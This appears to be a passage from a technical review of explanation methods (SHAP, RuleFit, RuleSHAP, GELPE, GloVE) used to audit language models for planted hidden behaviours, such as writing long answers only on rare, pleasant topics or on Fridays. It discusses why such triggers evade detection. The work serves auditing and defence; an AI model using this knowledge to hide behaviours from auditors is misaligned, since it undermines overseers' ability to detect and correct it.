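A trigger based on the date would be even harder to detect. If the model writes long answers only on Fridays, the same topic has the same eleven scores every day, so the change in length looks like random variation, and more data about the topics would not help.

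Every method of this kind needs a vocabulary, and every vocabulary has gaps. A ranking of words could pick out "Northwind", as Mor and colleagues' list picked out "Christmas", but it has no entry for "rare and pleasant". It would also miss the Friday trigger unless someone thought to record the day. Methods that build their rules from words or learned concepts have a wider vocabulary, but they can't eliminate the gaps. Sovrano suggests that a less restrictive scoring scheme could capture finer details of language, but that it might produce a very large number of text features to handle.

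The test is just as favourable without a perfect vocabulary, because it still supplies the properties that matter. In a real audit, someone has to guess them before the analysis starts. A simple way to make the test harder would be to keep the planted rule on commonality but delete the commonality column before running the explanation method. A good method should then find little, or at least report its rules with low confidence, rather than confidently attribute the behaviour to one of the ten remaining properties.

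## Ranking features with global SHAP

SHAP divides the credit for a single output among the input features. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced it in 2017, using a formula that Lloyd Shapley had published in 1953 for sharing a team's winnings among its players. Sovrano's test uses SHAP to divide the credit for one of the response scores, such as the length of the answer, among the eleven topic scores. Combining the shares from thousands of topics gives a global ranking of the eleven topic scores.

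### How SHAP divides the credit

SHAP compares the output with and without a feature, where "without" means that a background value replaces the real one. Let $v(S)$ be how far the output moves from its background level when only the features in the set $S$ have their real values. With $n$ features in the full set $N$, the Shapley value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

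The bracket is the amount feature $i$ adds when the features in $S$ are already present. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly those features come before $i$. The Shapley value is therefore the average amount a feature adds over all possible orders.

In a simplified version of the running example, the answer gets 10 units longer only if the topic is both rare and pleasant. The background topic is neither. For a topic that is both, there are two orders:

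- If commonality comes first, it adds 0, because the topic isn't pleasant yet. Positivity then adds 10.
- If positivity comes first, it adds 0, and commonality then adds 10.

Each feature gets (0 + 10)/2 = 5.

A second model adds 5 for a rare topic and another 5 for a pleasant one. Each feature adds 5 in either order, so each gets 5 again. A third model adds 10 if the topic is rare *or* pleasant. Whichever feature comes first adds 10 and the other adds nothing, so each again averages 5. We therefore can't tell from the numbers for this topic which of the three rules the model follows.

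*Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) lists the four requirements that only the Shapley value satisfies. Two of them are efficiency (the shares add up to the total effect) and symmetry (features with identical contributions get identical shares). Those two are enough to give "5 and 5" for all three rules, so the result isn't a calculation error.

### From single topics to a ranking

The three rules do give different Shapley values on other topics. Each cell below shows the value for commonality, then the value for positivity.

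| Topic | "And" rule | Sum | "Or" rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rare and pleasant | 5, 5 | 5, 5 | 5, 5 |
| Rare, not pleasant | 0, 0 | 5, 0 | 10, 0 |
| Common and pleasant | 0, 0 | 0, 5 | 0, 10 |
| Common, not pleasant | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

An auditor who compared these values topic by topic could work out the rule, but a global ranking discards that information. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) describes the usual method as averaging the absolute values over the data, so that positive and negative values don't cancel. If the four kinds of topic are equally frequent, commonality and positivity then tie under all three rules. Taking absolute values also removes the direction of each effect.

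Sovrano adds the standard deviation to the average:

$$\text{score}_i=\operatorname{mean}_k|\phi_{i,k}|+\operatorname{sd}_k|\phi_{i,k}|$$

Here $k$ indexes the topics. The eleven scores are then rescaled to sum to 1, and Sovrano's own rule extractor, RuleSHAP, uses them as weights.

Adding the standard deviation favours features that matter a lot for a few topics. Suppose that commonality adds 2,000 characters for 2% of topics and nothing for the rest, while technical complexity adds 100 characters to every answer. On the plain average, commonality scores 40 and technical complexity scores 100. Adding the standard deviation raises commonality to 320 and leaves technical complexity at 100. This helps find a planted trigger that rarely applies, but it is a choice about what "important" means. Sovrano chose this formula because it best recovered the planted behaviours, and tested it on the same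 behaviours, so the reported results are probably a little flattering.

### The background is a rare topic

The worked example used a common, unpleasant topic as its background. Sovrano instead uses the lowest scores in the data, so a missing feature takes a value at or near the minimum. On a scale from 1 to 5, that seems natural for a property like controversy, where 1 roughly means "none". But the lowest commonality score means "very rare", which already satisfies half of the trigger.

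This changes the credit considerably. For a topic with a commonality of 2 and a positivity of 4, replacing the commonality score with 1 leaves the topic rare, so commonality gets 0 and positivity gets all 10. Commonality's credit comes from common, pleasant topics. Its value there is −5, because a high score prevents the long answer, while positivity's value is +5. If rare and common topics are equally frequent among the pleasant ones, positivity's average absolute value is three times commonality's. An auditor who read these scores as importance would conclude that the model's behaviour depends mostly on positivity, even though the planted rule needs both conditions equally.

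### Looking up answers instead of asking the model

SHAP normally changes a model's inputs and records how the output changes. To explain a credit model's decision, for example, it changes the applicant's income and runs the model again. That is impossible here because a chatbot takes a topic as input rather than a row of eleven scores, so no one can give it a positivity score of 4 and a 1 for everything else.

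Sovrano's workaround is to look up the answer to a similar topic:

1. SHAP creates an invented row, for example the vaccination scheme's positivity score with background values in the other ten columns.
2. A program finds the real topic whose scores are closest to that row. If several are equally close, it picks one at random.
3. SHAP uses the recorded response score of that topic as the output for the invented row.

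SHAP therefore explains a table of the model's past answers and runs no new experiments on the model. The credit it gives to the vaccination scheme's positivity comes largely from what the model wrote about other topics. If rare topics in the table also tend to be complicated, the substitutes will tend to be complicated too, and SHAP can't hold complexity fixed to separate its effect from that of rarity.

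The substitutes may also be poor matches. Eleven features can be present or absent in 2,048 combinations, and many of these describe topics that hardly exist. For example, the full background row would have a 1 for positivity, negativity and neutrality, which means that texts about the topic are not favourable, critical or neutral. The closest real topic has to differ from that row in at least one feature.

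Sovrano checked the lookup on 24,576 invented rows. The median number of closest topics was one, and about 23% of rows had a tie. Picking one tied topic at random instead of averaging them changed the subjectivity score by 0.012 to 0.030 and the sentiment score by 0.035 to 0.044. This suggests that ties matter little, but the check doesn't measure how far the closest topic is from the invented row, which is the more serious worry. Sovrano claims no formal bound on the error. The figures also don't cover answer length, which has no fixed maximum and could vary much more between neighbours.

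### How often the ranking was right

Sovrano scores the rankings by mean reciprocal rank (MRR), which gives 1 for a correct answer in first place, 1/2 for second place, and so on. MRR@1 counts only correct answers in first place.

| Model | Univariate | Conjunctive | Non-convex | Overall MRR@1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
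| GPT-4o | 1 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Counting the first ten places raises the overall scores to between 0.51 and 0.62.

On the univariate template, SHAP ranks the right feature first for two models and misses it for three, even though this trigger is the simplest. The scores are also all-or-nothing, although the template has three planted pairs. For GPT-4o, weighting the three templates by their 3, 5 and 6 pairs would give an overall score of 0.50, but weights of 1, 5 and 6 give 0.417, close to the reported 0.41. The second set of weights also comes within 0.01 of every other overall figure, for all five models and for cut-offs at 1, 3 and 10. The univariate score therefore appears to rest on one pair per model. If this inference from the arithmetic is right, SHAP's totals cover only 12 of the 14 planted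 pairs.

If so, the univariate MRR@10 also gives the feature's rank directly. It is 0.5 for GPT-3.5 Turbo (second place), 0.14 for the smaller Llama model (seventh) and 0.25 for the larger one (fourth). A random ordering of eleven features would average 0.27, so SHAP did no better than chance on either Llama model.

A weakly expressed behaviour may explain some of these misses. Commonality and length were only weakly related in the smaller Llama model and GPT-3.5 Turbo. That doesn't explain the larger Llama model, which showed a stronger link than GPT-4o, where SHAP succeeded. (This assumes that the single pair is the one for length.)

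In the conjunctive column, SHAP finds exactly two of five pairs in every model, probably because a trigger with two features counts as found only when both have appeared in the ranking, which can't happen at first place. Three of the five pairs concern length or the judge's ratings of information overload and oversimplification, and depend on both commonality and positivity. The other two, subjectivity and framing, probably depend on positivity alone. If so, the highest possible score in this column is 0.40. The maximum for the non-convex template would be 0.50, which GPT-3.5 Turbo reaches, and the overall maximum would be 0.50 at first place and 0.75 over the first ten. SHAP's rankings would then be better than they appear from the raw numbers, at least for behaviours that depend on positivity.

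### What a high or low score means

Even with a perfect ranking, an auditor could draw the wrong conclusion from a feature's position. For example, *Explainable AI needs formalization* summarises proofs that SHAP and several other methods give weight to "suppressor" variables, which have no statistical link to the outcome. Suppose a model estimates the weight of the jam in a jar by subtracting the weight of the empty jar from the reading on the scales. Heavy jars don't contain more jam than light ones, but SHAP still gives the jar's weight a share of the credit. This correctly shows that the model uses the jar's weight, but it would mislead an auditor who wants to know which features are associated with more jam.

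A low score can also mislead. Bhattacharjee and colleagues construct a function of two features on data that form a ring. The function depends on the first feature, yet that feature's SHAP value is exactly 0 at every point on the ring. This is possible because SHAP combines feature values from different points, which produces inputs that lie off the ring. Those inputs never occur in the data, so one can choose the function's values there to cancel the first feature's influence.

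They propose shuffling each column of the data separately before computing and averaging the SHAP values, so that the average also covers the unnatural combinations. They prove that a feature whose SHAP value is 0 at all of these points can be discarded. In Sovrano's setting, shuffling would create more invented topics, which only the lookup table could answer. The guarantee would then apply to the lookup table, and an auditor still couldn't conclude that the chatbot ignores the feature.

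### The impossibility theorems

A more general objection comes from Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, who prove that SHAP and similar methods can do no better than random guessing at some questions about a model. The result has three ingredients:

- The attribution method is complete and linear. Complete means that the attributions add up to the difference between the output and its background level. Linear means that the attributions for a sum of models are the sums of their attributions. SHAP has both properties, and so does integrated gradients.
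- The class of possible models is moderately rich, meaning that it includes functions with enough bends. Neural networks easily satisfy this.
- The question is local, such as whether the output would rise or fall if one feature of this input increased slightly.

Under these conditions, no procedure for turning attributions into a yes-or-no answer is reliable for every model in the class. A procedure that returns "yes, the output rises" 80% of the time when the output does rise may return the same answer just as often when the output falls.

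A case with one feature shows the reason. Here are the answer lengths, in words, of two imaginary models:

| Positivity score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 120 | 150 | 150 | 180 | 200 |
| Model B | 120 | 90 | 90 | 300 | 200 |

If the five positivity scores are equally frequent, both models' answers average 160 words. For a topic with a positivity of 5, the attribution in both models must then be 200 − 160 = +40 by completeness. If the background is the lowest score instead, the attribution is +80 in both. But raising positivity from 4 to 5 lengthens the answer in model A and shortens it in model B. The attribution doesn't show this difference because it compares the topic with a distant background rather than with topics of similar positivity.

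The theorems apply only partly to Sovrano's test. They don't rule out a correct global ranking, which orders features by how much they matter over the whole set of topics. They also concern the worst case in a rich class of models, whereas the planted rules are short. The theorems therefore don't explain why SHAP missed the univariate trigger on three models. They do rule out using a topic's SHAP values to predict how the answer would change if the topic were slightly more common or more pleasant.

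However, feature attributions can fail even on simple functions. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves another impossibility result, for functions with just one group of correlated features, and argues that failure on such simple functions is more surprising than failure on complicated ones. Unlike Bilodeau and colleagues, it also gives a positive result: attributions to groups of features can succeed where attributions to single features fail.

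*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* recommends the more direct approach of stating the question precisely and then querying the model repeatedly. In the running example, an auditor could collect pairs of rare topics that differ mainly in how pleasant they are and compare the model's answers. This works once she suspects positivity, but it doesn't tell her which of the eleven properties to test.

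### Giving credit to combinations

The other remedy is to keep the attribution method but let it score combinations. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes the Shapley-Taylor index, which extends Shapley values from single features to sets of them. With two features, each one first gets what it adds on its own, and the pair gets whatever is left. For the rare and pleasant topic in the first worked example, the three rules now look different:

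| Rule | Commonality alone | Positivity alone | The pair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "And" | 0 | 0 | +10 |
| Sum | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| "Or" | 10 | 10 | −10 |

Testing every combination of features is difficult because there are so many. Eleven topic scores form only 55 pairs, but a prompt of 100 words has 4,950 pairs and about 75 million sets of five. *SPEX* (2025) avoids testing them all by assuming that only a few combinations matter. It hides different parts of the input, records how the output changes and fits an approximate function that can be used to compute both Shapley values and "and" interactions. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reports that SPEX still takes about 20,000 queries to explain a single input with 100 features.

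ProxySPEX needs about a tenth as many queries. It fits a set of small decision trees to the outputs and extracts the interactions from the trees. The method relies on the pattern that when a combination of features matters, smaller combinations of the same features usually matter too. Butler and colleagues observed this in 20 samples each from a sentiment task and an image-captioning task. A planted "and" rule fits the pattern. A good test of the method would be a rule that applies when a topic is rare or pleasant but not both, which would break the pattern because neither feature has any effect on average.

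In *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs*, Butler, Kang and colleagues (2026) give an example of what single-feature scores can miss. They rewrote the trolley problem, a moral dilemma about diverting a runaway trolley, so that it had a clear correct answer. GPT-4o mini answered correctly only 8% of the time. SHAP gave the most weight to individual occurrences of the word "trolley", but replacing them with "tram" or "streetcar" barely changed the results. SPEX found a strong interaction between two occurrences of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever". Replacing all four words with synonyms reduced the failure rate to almost zero.

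This is better evidence than a plausible-looking explanation, because the researchers changed the prompt and the model's behaviour changed as the explanation predicted. A control, such as replacing four other prominent words, would make the evidence stronger.

Sovrano's comparison doesn't include an interaction method, although eleven features would be few enough for one. Such a method would have the same problems with the lookup and the background. With the lowest scores as the background, the planted "and" rule has no interaction on rare, pleasant topics, because positivity alone triggers the long answer. The interaction appears only on common, pleasant topics, where it is −10. Even a correct interaction score would leave out the cut-offs.

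## Extracting rules: decision trees, RuleFit and RuleSHAP

Rule extraction provides the cut-offs that a feature ranking leaves out. It fits decision trees to the table of topic scores and response scores, then turns the paths through the trees into if-then rules. The simplest version uses a single tree, while RuleFit and RuleSHAP grow hundreds and then select which rules to keep.

### One decision tree

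A decision tree splits the topics in two, then splits each part again, each time using a threshold on one score. *From large language models to small logic programs* (Agiollo, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2024) uses the standard algorithm, CART. CART is greedy, meaning that it chooses the score and threshold that most reduce the error at each step, without planning ahead.

Suppose 1,000 topics are split equally into four groups: rare and pleasant, rare and unpleasant, common and pleasant, and common and unpleasant. Rare, pleasant topics get answers of 2,500 characters, and all others get answers of 500.

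1. The variance of the lengths is 750,000. The tree splits the topics at a commonality of 0.5. The common topics now all have answers of the same length, and the variance among the rare ones is 1,000,000, so the average falls to 500,000. (Positivity would have worked equally well, and the algorithm just picks one.)
2. The tree splits the rare topics at a positivity of 0.5, which leaves no variance in either part.
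3. The tree stops with three end points, or leaves. The path to each leaf is a rule:

*If commonality > 0.5, the answer has 500 characters.*

*If commonality ≤ 0.5 and positivity ≤ 0.5, the answer has 500 characters.*

*If commonality ≤ 0.5 and positivity > 0.5, the answer has 2,500 characters.*

The last one is the planted rule. But real answers vary for many other reasons, so a real tree keeps splitting. A tree with 128 leaves has at least seven conditions per path on average, and every path includes the first condition. If the first split is on technical complexity, the tree breaks the planted rule into two, one for complicated topics and one for simple ones. Each is true but narrower than the planted rule. In Sovrano's test, single trees recovered no planted rule exactly.

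### RuleFit

Friedman and Popescu (2008), in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*, grow many small trees and sort through the rules afterwards. Their method, RuleFit, has four steps:

1. Grow the trees by boosting. Each new tree fits what the earlier trees left unexplained, using a random part of the data. The trees vary in size, because a tree with two leaves gives only single-condition rules, while a tree with *L* leaves can give rules with up to *L* − 1 conditions.
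2. Take a rule from every branching point below the top, as well as from every leaf. A tree with six leaves gives ten rules. A short rule can therefore survive even if the tree goes on splitting below it.
3. Turn every rule into a column with a 1 for each topic that meets its conditions and a 0 for each topic that doesn't.
4. Predict the response score from a weighted sum of these columns, using LASSO, a kind of regression that sets most of the weights to exactly zero.

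The LASSO solves

$$\min_{\mathbf w}\ \tfrac12\lVert\mathbf v-\mathbf X\mathbf w\rVert_2^2+\alpha\sum_j|w_j|$$

Here $\mathbf v$ contains the response scores, $\mathbf X$ is the table of ones and zeros, and $w_j$ is the weight of rule $j$. The first term is the prediction error. The second penalizes the size of the weights, and a larger $\alpha$ removes more rules. According to Friedman and Popescu, 80% to 90% of the weights are typically zero.

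In the example, the planted rule with a weight of 2,000, added to a base length of 500, predicts the length of every answer exactly. So does a pair of rules that adds 2,000 for rare topics and subtracts 2,000 for topics that are both rare and unpleasant. The penalty is 4,000α for the pair and 2,000α for the single rule, so the LASSO keeps the single rule.

The same arithmetic separates "and" from "or". If the long answers went to topics that are rare *or* pleasant, the cheapest exact description would be a base length of 2,500 (which carries no penalty) and one rule:

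*If commonality > 0.5 and positivity ≤ 0.5, the answer gets shorter.*

The LASSO is less reliable when two columns are nearly identical, as "rare and pleasant" and "complicated and pleasant" may be. Moving weight between them then barely changes the error and leaves the penalty the same, so a few unusual topics can determine which rule the auditor sees.

Friedman and Popescu also add the original features as columns, because yes-or-no rules are a clumsy way to describe a steady trend. Sovrano's formulas contain only rules, which suits implanted behaviours that depend on thresholds.

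### Why RuleFit ranks rare rules low

RuleFit can leave hundreds of rules with non-zero weights, so their order matters. Friedman and Popescu define the importance of a rule as

$$I_j=|w_j|\sqrt{s_j(1-s_j)}$$

where $s_j$ is the share of topics that meet the rule's conditions. The square root is largest, at 0.5, for a rule that covers half the topics.

Suppose a planted instruction adds 2,000 characters for 2% of topics, and an ordinary habit adds 600 characters for half of them. The planted instruction scores 2,000 × 0.14 = 280, and the habit scores 600 × 0.5 = 300. The habit ranks higher, although the planted instruction adds more than three times as many characters where it applies.

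This formula suits Friedman and Popescu's purpose of measuring how much a rule influences predictions on average over all the data. But an auditor looking for a hidden instruction may most need to find one with a narrow trigger.

The LASSO itself also works against rare rules. In a model with one rule and a base level, it shrinks the weight by

$$\frac{\alpha}{N s(1-s)}$$

where $N$ is the number of topics. A rule that covers 2% of the topics loses about 13 times as much weight as a rule that covers half of them. One could cancel this effect by rescaling the columns. Friedman and Popescu deliberately don't, because an estimate from a handful of cases is unreliable.

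### RuleSHAP

Sovrano's RuleSHAP keeps RuleFit's structure but uses global SHAP weights in two places. (*Discovery and inference beyond linearity for epidemiological data* (2025) uses the same name for a different method based on Bayesian regression.) The SHAP weights of the eleven topic scores sum to 1. Suppose positivity has a weight of 0.60, commonality 0.20, technical complexity 0.06 and time variability 0.04, and the other seven share the remaining 0.10.

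RuleSHAP uses the boosting library XGBoost to grow 300 trees, each at most five levels deep. It draws about one feature for each level of a tree, with a probability equal to the feature's SHAP weight, instead of comparing all the features at every split as an ordinary tree does. Training then sets only the thresholds.

The two-condition rule can appear in its shortest form if a tree uses commonality and positivity on its first two levels, in either order. This has probability 2 × 0.60 × 0.20 = 0.24, or about 72 of the 300 trees. With equal weights, the probability would be 2/121, or about 5 trees.

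**Selecting the rules.** The LASSO now has a different penalty for each rule:

$$\min_{\mathbf w}\ \tfrac12\lVert\mathbf v-\mathbf X\mathbf w\rVert_2^2+\alpha\sum_j\frac{|w_j|}{\rho_j+\varepsilon}$$

Here $\rho_j$ is the average SHAP weight of the features in rule $j$, and $\varepsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. Ignoring $\varepsilon$, the penalty factor is $1/\rho_j$.

| Features in the rule | Average SHAP weight | Penalty factor |
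| --- | --- | --- |
| Commonality and positivity | 0.40 | 2.5 |
| Technical complexity and time variability | 0.05 | 20 |
| Positivity | 0.60 | 1.7 |
| Commonality, positivity and technical complexity | 0.29 | 3.5 |

The rule with two weak features has to reduce the error much more to be kept. But a rule that leaves out commonality has a lower penalty than the correct rule, because dropping the weaker feature raises the average. In the clean example the correct rule still wins, since positivity alone would wrongly predict long answers for common, pleasant topics. With noisy data and few common topics, the incomplete rule could win.

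**Ranking the rules.** RuleSHAP sorts the rules by $|w_j|$ alone, so the planted rule in the earlier example scores 2,000 and the habit 600. However, a rule based on very few topics can also reach the top. Sovrano's settings allow a leaf with only four topics, and four answers may be unusually long by chance. The LASSO is the main protection against such rules. With 8,000 topics and equal penalty factors, it shrinks the weight of a four-topic rule 500 times as much as the weight of a rule covering half the topics.

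For GPT-4o under template b3, the highest-ranked rule for answer length is the planted one, with a weight of about 2,006. The second rule, with a weight of only 111, applies to topics that score 2 for commonality, at least 3 for positivity and exactly 3 for interdisciplinarity. It may therefore reflect the instruction to write convoluted prose, which could make answers a little longer. Any topic that meets this rule also meets the first, so its weight is added to the first rule's and represents a further increase in an already long answer. An auditor who read the second rule by itself could easily misunderstand it.

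### What the two proofs establish

Sovrano gives a proof sketch for each use of SHAP, starting with the trees. Suppose $r$ of the $d$ features are relevant, their SHAP weights sum to $q$, and a path has $L$ levels with an independent draw at each. The path misses every relevant feature with probability $(1-q)^L$, so it includes at least one with probability $1-(1-q)^L$. With equal weights, this probability would be $1-(1-r/d)^L$, which is lower whenever $q>r/d$.

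With the illustrative weights, $q$ is 0.80, and the probability of drawing at least one of the two features over five levels is 99.97%, compared with 63% for equal weights. A conjunctive trigger needs both features, and the probability of drawing both is 66%, compared with 12% for equal weights. But even 12% of 300 trees is about 37 trees, so coverage alone is probably not the main obstacle. Steering may help more by making the rule appear more often in its short form, without extra conditions.

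The second sketch compares RuleSHAP's selection step to the adaptive LASSO, which first estimates the weight of every column. It then applies a penalty factor of $1/|\tilde\beta_j|^\gamma$ to each column, where $\tilde\beta_j$ is the first estimate and $\gamma$ is a positive constant. *Doubly Robust Adaptive LASSO for Effect Modifier Discovery* (2020) explains that with more data, the penalties on irrelevant columns grow without limit, while those on relevant columns settle at a constant.

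*Adaptive Lasso, Transfer Lasso, and Beyond* (2023) states that the probability of selecting exactly the right columns tends to 1 if the error of the first estimate shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$ and the overall penalty $\lambda_n$ satisfies $\lambda_n/\sqrt n\to0$ and $\lambda_n n^{(\gamma-1)/2}\to\infty$.

Sovrano replaces the first estimate with the SHAP weights. Let $\omega_j=1/(\rho_j+\varepsilon)$ be the penalty factor, $S$ the set of relevant rules, and $\lambda_N$ the overall penalty when the error term is an average over $N$ topics. The conditions become

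$$\lambda_N\max_{j\in S}\omega_j\to0\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sqrt N\,\lambda_N\min_{j\notin S}\omega_j\to\infty$$

The relevant rules must also have large enough effects, and the data must make it possible to tell them apart from the others.

The adaptive LASSO starts with a separate estimate for every column, but SHAP gives one weight per feature. RuleSHAP therefore applies the same penalty factor to "commonality ≤ 0.5 and positivity > 0.5" as to "commonality ≤ 0.7 and positivity > 0.3", however many topics the auditor collects. It has no advantage over an ordinary LASSO in choosing between rules that have the right features but different thresholds. This fits Sovrano's error analysis, in which most misses had the right response score or direction but at least one wrong condition or threshold.

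The guarantee also describes what happens as the data grow without limit. *Variable Selection with Second-Generation P-Values* (2020) says that with a finite sample, it can be hard to find adaptive LASSO settings that select the right columns. *High-dimensional Linear IV with BRIDGE and Adaptive LASSO* (2025) calls a good first estimate a "strong prerequisite". Sovrano doesn't prove that SHAP weights meet this standard, and acknowledges that the assumptions fail if the weights are uninformative or misleading.

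### If SHAP is wrong

Suppose the planted rule depends only on commonality, but SHAP gives commonality a weight of 0.02. The probability that commonality appears anywhere on a five-level path falls from 38% with equal weights to about 10%. If a tree still produces the correct rule, that rule has a penalty factor of 50.

Both steps use the same SHAP weights, so the second can't correct a mistake in the first. RuleFit's trees could still discover commonality by comparing all eleven features, but a RuleSHAP tree can only use the features drawn for it. The planted rule might then be missing from the output, or appear far down the list, below rules that use features SHAP overrated. The auditor couldn't tell from the list that this had happened. SHAP appears to have ranked the right feature only seventh for the univariate template in the smaller Llama model.

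### One rule, one range

A rule whose conditions are joined by "and" covers only one range of each feature, so the trigger for convoluted prose (interdisciplinarity scores of 1, 3 and 5) needs several rules. Trees have difficulty finding these rules. If topics are spread evenly over the five scores, the best first threshold on interdisciplinarity explains only a sixth of the variance that the trigger causes, whereas one threshold explains all of it for a univariate trigger. A greedy tree may therefore split on another feature first. Isolating the score 3 takes two thresholds on interdisciplinarity, so RuleSHAP has to draw that feature for at least two levels of the same tree.

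Even a set of rules that describes the planted behaviour exactly may not resemble the instruction. Suppose that the model writes convoluted prose at scores 1, 3 and 5, which raises the fog index by 8 points. Three rules that each add 8 points for one of these scores have a total penalty of 24 multiplied by both α and the penalty factor. Two rules that subtract 8 points from a higher base level for scores 2 and 4 are just as exact, but they reduce the 24 to 16, so the LASSO would choose them. An auditor would read that prose gets easier at 2 and 4, and would have to work out the planted behaviour from these exceptions.

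In their later work, Sovrano and colleagues combine RuleSHAP's rules with "or", and keep a rule only if it improves the Matthews correlation coefficient. This measure is 1 when the combined rule picks out exactly the right inputs and 0 when it does no better than chance. If the trigger is a score of 1, 3 or 5 and topics are spread evenly across the scores, a rule that covers only 1 would reach 0.41. Adding a rule for 5 raises this to 0.67, and adding one for 3 raises it to 1. Combining rules this way can describe a trigger with gaps, provided that RuleSHAP has extracted the individual rules.

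### Building rules directly from text

Some methods avoid the fixed list of topic scores and take their vocabulary from the text. Agiollo and colleagues' method, GELPE, builds rules from words:

1. A local attribution method scores the words in each text, and GELPE averages the scores for each word over the whole collection.
2. GELPE keeps the highest-scoring words for each class, as well as pairs of these words that occur close together.
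3. It turns each text into a row of yes-or-no answers about whether these words and pairs occur. With "animal", "face" and "legs" as the important words, "the dog is an animal with four legs" becomes yes, no, yes for the single words.
4. A CART tree learns to imitate the classifier's outputs from these rows, and each leaf gives a rule.

The auditor must read the rules in order, because each applies only if none of the earlier ones does. In a 32-rule explanation of a classifier for spam comments on YouTube, the last rule labels a comment as spam if none of the other 31 applies. Some earlier rules look sensible, such as those that mention "subscribe" or the misspelling "suscribe".

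How often the rules agree with the classifier depends heavily on the attribution method. With the 50 most important words per class, rules based on LIME agreed with the YouTube classifier on 88% of comments, and rules based on SHAP on only 43%, which is worse than guessing between two classes. Having more rules doesn't necessarily improve agreement. For a classifier of moral values in tweets about the 2016 US election, one attribution method led to 639 rules with an average of about 20 conditions, which agreed with the classifier on 59% of tweets. Another led to 16 rules with about four conditions, which agreed on 68%.

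GELPE has no obvious way to express "rare", since no particular word marks a rare topic. *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues, 2025) builds rules from concepts rather than words to explain language models that judge whether a prompt is harmful. One of these models wrongly flagged a question about cutting the heads off fish before cooking them.

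Their local method, CLoVE, has another language model suggest concepts for and against the verdict. LIME then identifies the words that influenced the judge, and another model discards any concept that these words don't support. The resulting explanation is that the judge flagged the prompt because of "cutting off heads" and "distressing imagery", despite the "culinary context" and "genuine inquiry".

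The global method, GloVE, merges similar concepts from many local explanations into groups. A language model proposes names for each group, and a separate program chooses the name that covers the most concepts in it. The results are rules such as "harmful if the prompt has this concept, despite that one".

Gajcin and colleagues measured how often the rules gave the same verdict as two judges, Granite Guardian and LlamaGuard:

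| Dataset | Granite Guardian, GloVE | Granite Guardian, GELPE | LlamaGuard, GloVE | LlamaGuard, GELPE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AgentHarm | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| BeaverTails | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| HarmBench | 0.98 | 0.34 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| OpenAIMod | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| SafeRLHF | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 0.95 | 0.22 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| XSTest | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.63 |

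GloVE is clearly better for Granite Guardian. For LlamaGuard, GELPE agrees slightly more often on most datasets, but plain agreement is misleading when one verdict is much more common than the other. GloVE has the higher F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, on three of the datasets, including XSTest, where it scores 0.66 and GELPE scores 0.08. The highest agreement rates are also less impressive than they look, because SimpleSafetyTests consists of harmful prompts, and a single rule that labels everything as harmful would agree with a competent judge almost every time.

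In a user study, 18 people from the researchers' organisation saw either GloVE's or GELPE's rules and predicted a judge's verdict on ten XSTest prompts. They were right 60% of the time with GloVE and 58% with GELPE, which isn't a significant difference. Participants still found GloVE's rules more useful (p = 0.04). The study had no group that worked without rules, so it can't show whether either method helped. The rules also limited accuracy, because someone who applied GloVE's rules perfectly would have matched the judges on only 60% to 74% of XSTest prompts.

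Sovrano left GELPE and GloVE out of the comparison because GELPE works only with the presence of words in text classification and GloVE has no public code. The two methods' own evaluations measure agreement with a model's outputs, not recovery of an implanted rule. If an implanted behaviour changes the verdict on 2% of prompts, an explanation that misses it can still agree with the model on the other 98%. A method could also recover the implanted rule exactly and explain nothing else about the model's behaviour.

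## Unknown behaviours, false alarms and checking a rule

Sovrano counts a planted rule as exactly recovered if any rule on a method's list has the same features, equivalent thresholds and the same response score. An auditor doesn't know which rule to look for, and the lists are long. Sovrano reports that RuleSHAP returned 943 rules for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 1,360 for the larger Llama model, 1,391 for GPT-4o mini, 1,747 for the smaller Llama model and 2,316 for GPT-4o. Reading the GPT-4o rules at half a minute each would take about 19 hours.

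RuleSHAP ranks the rules separately for each response score, so the auditor could choose to read just the top rule in each ranking. Under template b1, that leaves seven rules. Even if the method works perfectly, only three of them are planted, and the other four concern response scores outside the answer key. The three templates together have 21 rankings but only 14 planted pairs, and the recovery score ignores the top rule in the other seven rankings.

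A high rank means that the response score changes a lot where the rule applies. This helps when one rule is far ahead of the rest, as the planted rule is in GPT-4o's ranking for answer length under b3. But the rank doesn't show whether a rule comes from a hidden instruction or an ordinary habit. The sixth rule in that ranking is that answers get shorter for common topics that span few fields. None of the instructions included this, so it could be a habit of GPT-4o, a side effect of another instruction, or noise. The planted rule itself doesn't look suspicious, since longer answers about obscure, pleasant topics could easily be a harmless editorial preference.

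### Looking for a cue that nobody has named

Adebayo and colleagues studied this problem in image classifiers in 2022. They trained models on images in which an artefact indicated one of the labels. In one dataset, they pasted a hospital tag onto the hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty. For other models, the artefact was a striped pattern or a blurred background.

They then checked that each model used its artefact. They took images the model had not assigned to the class linked to the artefact, added the artefact, and counted how many moved into that class. They counted a model as relying on the artefact if more than 85% of the images moved. For a normal model, fewer than 10% could move, for every artefact and every class.

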